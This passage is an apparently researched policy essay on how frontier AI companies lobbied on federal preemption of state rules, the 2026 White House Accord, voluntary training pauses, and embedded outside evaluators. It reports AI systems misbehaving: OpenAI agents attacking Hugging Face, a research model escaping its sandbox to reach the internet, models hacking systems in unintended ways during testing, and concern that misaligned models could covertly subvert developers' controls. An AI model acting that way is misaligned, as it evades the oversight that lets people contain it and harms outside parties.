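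Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed the same day, also asked the administration to support preemption of state laws on frontier models. It called this "properly a federal prerogative". Google wanted the Commerce Department to create voluntary tests for the major risks, write guidelines on scaling models responsibly and help build a market of private evaluators. It thought technical standards were often better than "defining specific terms or thresholds in law or policy", because standards keep up with the technology more easily. It also argued that developers should not be responsible for misuse by their customers or end users. A terrorist who used a model to make a biological weapon would be an end user, so the developer might not face a legal limit before the attack or a lawsuit after it.

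Google has come closest to requesting government thresholds in the same document. It wanted the United States to work with allied countries to "drive global alignment around risk thresholds" and security protocols for frontier models. Google did not define "risk thresholds", but the sentence also covers standards for "advanced model capabilities", so it probably meant capability thresholds like those in its own safety framework. Aligning thresholds is also different from deciding where they should be, since every country could agree on a lax one. Given Google's preference for standards over law, it seems to have been asking governments to help spread thresholds that industry would largely write.

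Google paired this with a proposal for "home government" testing. A developer would work with its own government on narrow national security assessments, and other countries would accept the results, which would spare companies repeated tests. Google wrote of developers demonstrating "collaboration" with their government, but did not describe a test that could keep a model off the market.

Anthropic (2025) had replied a week earlier. It asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and to build the staff and classified computing facilities needed to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It wrote that if there was evidence that AI systems posed critical national security risks, developers "should be required" to test for them. This would have required developers to measure the danger without setting a limit on it, and it depended on evidence that the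 government could not yet produce. Still, only Anthropic's submission, of the three, proposed compulsory safety tests. The request looks modest given Anthropic's forecast in the same document that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields could arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Anthropic did not mention preemption. TechNet, a trade group to which all three companies belonged, suggested a moratorium on state laws about frontier development "until national standards are adopted". As during the fight over SB 1047, Anthropic was paying dues to a group that asked for something Anthropic itself had not requested.

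The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for international standards, more voluntary testing by government experts, and research on measuring AI risk. It took no position on preemption, which is unsurprising because it does not lobby and its members disagreed. It also left out thresholds, which is more surprising because it had published a brief on them the month before.

After the administration published its plan, Anthropic welcomed the parts on safety testing but wrote that transparency standards for AI development were still a crucial next step.

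### The proposed ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate later cut the ban to five years. The consumer group Public Citizen counted at least 200 existing laws that even the shorter ban would have blocked, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving vehicles. Neither version included federal safety rules. If either had become law, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

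Dario Amodei opposed the proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a June *New York Times* op-ed. He understood the motives behind it but called it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology moving so fast, according to The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*. He argued that without a federal plan, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop. He wanted a federal transparency standard and objected to removing state rules before federal ones existed.

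By contrast, lobbyists for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for it on behalf of members that included all four companies. He argued that it would help America in the race against China. None of the four would comment, according to AppleInsider.

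A trade association's campaign is weaker evidence of a company's position than the company's own letter, because a member may disagree with the campaign or have little involvement in it. This applies to Google here as much as to Anthropic, a member of TechNet. But Google had asked for the frontier part of the ban in its own name three months earlier, whereas Anthropic's chief executive had contradicted his trade group in a national newspaper.

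The evidence about OpenAI is less direct. Sam Altman told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" for the United States to adopt rules like the EU's, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Big Tech lobbies US for 10-year ban against AI regulation* (2025). He was objecting to strict rules, whoever writes them, which doesn't establish that he supported the moratorium. OpenAI's March request was also much narrower than the moratorium, since it covered only frontier security and only the companies that joined the partnership. But the two proposals would have had a similar effect on who sets limits on catastrophic risk, because each would have kept states from regulating the leading developers without giving a federal body the power to do it.

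On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. But by late August OpenAI, Google and Meta were pressing both the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that state legislators already expected such a push the day after the vote.

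### Voluntary review in June 2026

The administration's approach to frontier models relied on cooperation. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine their new models before release, as the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports. Anthropic had already signed a testing agreement with CAISI's predecessor. In early June President Trump issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Khan, in the markup of OpenAI's blueprint, calls the order's approach "voluntary preclearance", meaning companies could choose to have the government review a model before release.

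The two companies that have called most loudly for regulation, OpenAI and Anthropic, both wanted more than the order provided. In its blueprint, OpenAI called the order "an important step forward" but also asked Congress to make evaluations compulsory. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted the order itself to require testing.

That same month, the administration also effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6, without waiting for either company to volunteer, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI calls the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the request is hard to call voluntary because the government had just restricted a competitor's models.

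In the same week as the order and OpenAI's blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Legislators use such drafts to collect comments before introducing a bill, and this one gave companies a bipartisan text to respond to while Trump was urging Congress to override state AI rules.

Anthropic answered the president's request in a public statement that month. It told Congress not to block state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law on "catastrophic AI risks", and asked for mandatory independent tests of the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The company had some reason to keep quiet, because opposing the president on another subject was unlikely to help it get off a national security blacklist. It had been blacklisted after refusing to let the military use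 its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary had turned down its request to reconsider.

The statement did not define "rigorous". This mattered in October, when Anthropic's draft bill would have displaced the main state laws without meeting the conditions in the company's own June framework.

### When federal law should override the states

ARI tried to define a federal law strong enough to justify preemption. It set out six minimum conditions:

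- Developers do not set the safety standards alone.
- The standards are mandatory, and a government authority has the final say over them.
- Every frontier model has to pass a substantive evaluation before release, and the public can see the results.
- The law contains a clear and fair procedure for restricting or pausing a model when its developer breaks the standards or the model poses "substantial risks to public safety".
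- Independent assessors verify that developers comply. Government does this work at first, and may later hand it to private firms that it has approved.
- Preemption is limited to the specific function that Congress has taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risk.

A bill that failed any of the first five conditions should not preempt any state law on frontier AI. Even a bill that met all five should not protect a company from lawsuits just because the company had complied with it.

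States would keep their full authority until Congress "enacts and implements" a strong framework. Requiring implementation addresses Khan's worry that Congress could displace state laws years before the federal tests and assessors existed. Khan also points out that OpenAI's blueprint would preempt state laws covering "the same frontier safety risks", a phrase that courts would have to interpret if Congress did not define it. ARI would have courts resolve any such ambiguity in favour of the states.

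None of the three companies' proposals from summer 2026 meets all six conditions. OpenAI's blueprint fails the third and fourth most clearly, because a model that did badly in its evaluation could still go on sale. Anthropic's June framework does better on those two, but it would let developers write their own safety policies. It would also start with private evaluators and perhaps add government ones later, the reverse of ARI's order. Demis Hassabis's standards body might eventually meet the third condition, but it could fail the second, because Hassabis left the government's control over the pass mark unsettled.

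ARI goes further, writing that none of the proposals required developers' safety practices to adequately address the risks. This is a little harsh on Anthropic, whose framework included an option for an agency to block a model that posed a "significant risk" even if the developer had completed its paperwork.

ARI asks government to define the standard, which the companies have mostly not requested. But its six conditions are no more numerical than the companies' requests. Congress could satisfy all six with a law that banned "substantial" risks and let the regulator decide what "substantial" meant. That would still be a real change, because a public authority would have to interpret the word before a model went on sale.

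### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump called the two-page document morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, and he said that AI companies should police themselves. In a separate executive order the same day, he told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The order does not address how much risk is acceptable.

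Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to check the same thing, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. The companies would also meet regularly to develop common safety standards.

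The accord's four layers contain no risk threshold. The first mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats but doesn't specify what severity or likelihood of harm would be unacceptable, or which model capabilities would require a developer to stop. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore approve controls that worked as intended and still allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe each year.

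The accord's closest thing to a limit is the promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Taken literally, this allows no such incidents, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that their models had done this during testing. If it happens again, the accord requires the company only to fix the problem.

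In this respect the accord is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at least promised to set their own thresholds and stay below them. The accord's opening principle is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of what Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

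At first the commitments had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
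| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against. Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. The last item is also softly worded, as the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

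The "minimum internal standards" might eventually contain limits on risk, but "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The accord also leaves open whether its measures will become law. A law that only copied them would make the monitoring and audits compulsory but still let the companies decide how much risk is acceptable, much as SB 53 does.

A company that wants legislation can reasonably accept auditors in the meantime, so signing the accord doesn't prove that it prefers voluntary rules. Publicly turning down the president would also have harmed the companies, particularly Anthropic. Amodei was still asking for binding law two months later. But any legislator who would rather not act can now point to a signed agreement with dates attached.

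### Company money and executives' money

Leading AI companies had spent at least $55.7 million on the 2026 midterm elections by late September, according to a *New York Times* count cited in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model* (Wilkins, 2026). The total is weak evidence of where the companies stood on preemption, because the money went to groups with opposing goals.

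In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. The donation is consistent with what Anthropic told Congress in June. It could also help Anthropic commercially if the resulting rules suited it better than its competitors.

The best-known spending connected with OpenAI came from Greg Brockman personally. He was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The group wants a single national framework to replace differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman and his wife also gave $25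 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main political group supporting President Trump.

None of this money came from OpenAI, and Brockman, its president, was one of several donors to Leading the Future, so the group's choice of target may not have been his. The group's campaign is still awkward for OpenAI, which endorsed the RAISE Act in June 2026 as a step towards national standards, after the group had spent months trying to keep the Act's sponsor out of Congress.

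Ordinary lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Lobbyists have to disclose which bills they worked on but not which side they took, so these disclosures are a poor guide to what a company wanted.

### How well the federal record fits the calls

OpenAI has the widest gap between its public calls and its federal record. It asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and less than two years later it asked for protection from state safety rules in return for cooperation that it could withdraw. In September 2026 Lehane criticised the system in which AI labs set their own rules, but the submission he had signed 18 months earlier would have protected that system from the states. OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models became more dangerous, and its 2026 proposals offer much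 more in exchange, including compulsory evaluations and audits. But it wanted preemption both in 2025, when it offered voluntary tests, and in 2026, when it offered mandatory ones. This suggests that OpenAI cares at least as much about having a single set of rules as about how strict they are.

Anthropic's federal record is more consistent with its public calls. It opposed the moratorium when much of the industry supported it, and spent its own money on the same side. The October draft is the main exception, and a serious one, because a bill shows what a company would accept in practice. Anthropic's membership of TechNet counts against it less because the company publicly contradicted the group.

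Google's official position does not fully match that of Hassabis, one of its most senior executives. Hassabis wants models to pass a test before they can enter the American market. Google argued in its 2025 submission that governments "should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. The two statements are not strictly contradictory, because the submission was discussing foreign rules on development and Hassabis was discussing release in the United States. But a legislator could find support in them for either view of whether Google would back a compulsory test, and only the submission was an official request from the company.

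## What the companies did when restraint was costly

In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its training, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies also let outside evaluators work inside their offices. No law required these actions, so they can help show how sincere the companies' calls for regulation are.

### Three kinds of sincerity

A company's leaders can sincerely believe that the danger is real without wanting the rule they ask for, perhaps because they trust themselves more than any regulator. They can also sincerely want a law that binds everyone, yet refuse to slow down alone for safety before it passes.

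Voluntary restraint is direct evidence that a company will make sacrifices and indirect evidence that its leaders believe what they say. It is poor evidence that they want a government rule, because a company may restrain itself in the hope of making a law unnecessary. The company's lobbying record is better evidence of whether they want one.

Costly actions are stronger evidence of concern than statements because a company that didn't care would be less likely to take them. How much stronger depends on the other possible reasons for acting, so when a company delays a model, those reasons matter as much as the length of the delay. Suppose a company that cared about the danger would delay a model 60% of the time in some situation, and an indifferent company would do so 30% of the time, perhaps because its security needed fixing or its product schedule had a gap. An observer who started with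 even odds that the company cared should move only to two to one after seeing a delay. If the indifferent company would delay just 5% of the time, the odds would move to twelve to one.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). The announcement came about a month after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack was the main cause.

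In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Landymore (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the model broke out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

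Both pauses probably delayed OpenAI relative to its competitors. But a company indifferent to harming others would also have had good reasons to stop. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits, and a model that escapes its sandbox can damage its developer's own systems.

The changes that outlasted the September pause are somewhat better evidence. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These measures will continue to take time after the publicity has faded, although they also protect OpenAI from repeating a damaging accident.

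OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart. It was responding to particular failures, not to a risk level it had announced beforehand.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as damage control. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy. He wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

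The company also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). It moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

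Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic delayed only pretraining and could continue to improve its existing models, so it probably lost less than six weeks.

StanislavKrym posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong (*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026), where readers debated what it proved. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to keep racing, an employee would probably expose it. A third, RogerDearnaley, noted that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less of its lead than it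 would have in a normal autumn.

A delay might also help to keep employees who worry about safety. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, whatever its leaders think about catastrophe.

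Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. The rise suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious commercial sacrifice. It doesn't show that they liked the delay, because share prices move for many reasons and the company also disclosed a major cryptographic discovery that day.

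The delay is still the best evidence that a frontier developer will give up some of its lead for safety. Anthropic acted without a public emergency, in a race that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects to be decided by months. But he described the condition for restarting only as "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company had at the time. Without a way to measure that standard, outsiders won't be able to tell in January whether Anthropic has met it or lowered it.

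### Fourteen days instead of sixty

Amodei also announced an experimental waiting period. Lotz reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait sets research back by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make research 10% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait would set research back by about 1.4 days, a 60-day wait by six days, and a 90-day wait by nine. The delay would be much greater if the new model were a much better researcher than its predecessor, which is also when the wait would matter most.

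The Straits Times sees the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace. That pressure is probably part of the reason, but the gap also fits Anthropic's argument about collective action, because a legal waiting period would hold back its competitors as well. Amodei said that the 14-day wait might get longer and that even a short wait stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

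The 14-day wait shows that Anthropic will accept a small disadvantage alone, which is consistent with wanting a stricter rule for everyone. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had said what would make it lengthen the wait, such as a certain increase in the speed of its research.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The argument for such access is that tests on a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they work covertly against their developers, adds that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor long before either is released.

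Anthropic kept the promise fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced that a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees got company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

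A METR report from 5 November on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much the power to redact matters. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

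The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026) replied for Anthropic in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

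Anthropic wants elected governments to decide how fast AI should advance, yet here it withheld from elected politicians much of the evidence on how fast its own AI is advancing. The worry about helping competitors is legitimate, and a committee of MPs is not a regulator, but Anthropic could have offered the MPs a confidential briefing or given the full report to Britain's AI Security Institute.

The evaluators have already revealed something the public would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR also read a private version, which stated this with less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor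 of 2 overall".

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's scaling policy treats research as automated if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If both documents measure the same thing, Anthropic was below one of its own capability thresholds according to the public version, but might have crossed that threshold according to the private one. METR's later figures don't establish whether it had. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast, and the margin of error easily includes two.

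### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

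METR has also acknowledged making compromises in an earlier project. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, staff set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

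Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, since Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it liked and a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it is weaker, because METR has since published harsh judgements of the company.

Anthropic's choice of Accenture raises a different problem, the evaluator's independence. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, meaning that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so although it may do careful work, it has more reason than a nonprofit to keep a major AI developer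 happy. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
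- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms give the evaluators some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions weaken its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

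This is still less than employee-level access, because OpenAI agrees in advance what each group may examine. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he welcomes the programme and considers the partners credible. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

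Limited access is a reasonable start, particularly for a company that had just had two containment failures. It will look like caution if OpenAI widens access after the first assessments, but otherwise Altman will have received credit in September for a promise the company didn't keep.

### Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum

Reporting on the pauses and delays of 2026 mentions none by Google DeepMind. In VandeHei and Allen's account of what the leading labs did on 30 November, Google DeepMind's contribution was Hassabis's endorsement of Andy Burnham's proposed agreement, and giving that endorsement required no sacrifice from Google. Google has agreed to hire an outside auditor under the White House Accord, but so have the other five signatories.

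There is no public evidence that Google has made a significant sacrifice for the kind of limit that Hassabis supports. It may have delayed a model without announcing it, which would be at least as good a sign of concern as a public delay. Hassabis has also asked for less than Amodei, so Google would have to do less to act consistently with his position. The Forum cannot pause training because it does not train models.

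### Whether Anthropic could show that its risk was low

On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is the best outside evidence on whether a developer could prove that it met a risk threshold.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker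 than the public evidence suggested.

Amodei had recognised part of this problem in September, when he wrote that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken with time. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the risk will rise as the models improve, and METR thinks Anthropic is improving them about twice as fast as before. Better safeguards could compensate, but METR was not relying on safeguards in October.

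The review also shows why the required level of confidence matters in a risk threshold. Anthropic would have passed under a rule that blocked only models that were probably too dangerous, but it would probably have failed under one that required strong evidence of safety, even though METR thought the risk was low.

### The number nobody has published

None of the three developers appears to have published a numerical risk threshold of its own, either in its safety policy or as a proposal for a government to approve. The Frontier Model Forum has not suggested one for its members.

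RogerDearnaley writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 15–25%. The risk he forecasts is far above what regulators accept in other industries, but the forecast does not set a limit on what Anthropic may do.

RogerDearnaley also explains how someone could hold that view and keep building. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful company leads, but only a 60% chance if it stops and others lead. Stopping alone would double the risk, from 20% to 40%. On this reasoning, a company has no fixed limit on risk and accepts any risk lower than the one it expects if it stops. Before approving such a standard, a government would have to decide whether the company was right about its competitors, and every company has an incentive to think it is the careful one.

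The companies' best defence is that nobody can yet measure the risk well enough for a precise limit to help, and METR's review gives this some support. But executives who estimate the odds of a global catastrophe can't easily argue that such probabilities are meaningless.

The missing number also contrasts with the costs the companies have accepted. Anthropic gave up six weeks of pretraining, which is worth a great deal of money, while publishing a figure would cost almost nothing at first. But once Anthropic announced the yearly probability of catastrophe it considered too high, METR could report whether the evidence showed that the company was below it. Given the October evidence, METR might have answered "probably, but not demonstrably". Anthropic would then have had to stop, raise the figure or publicly settle for weaker proof, a choice it never faces when it defines its own delay.
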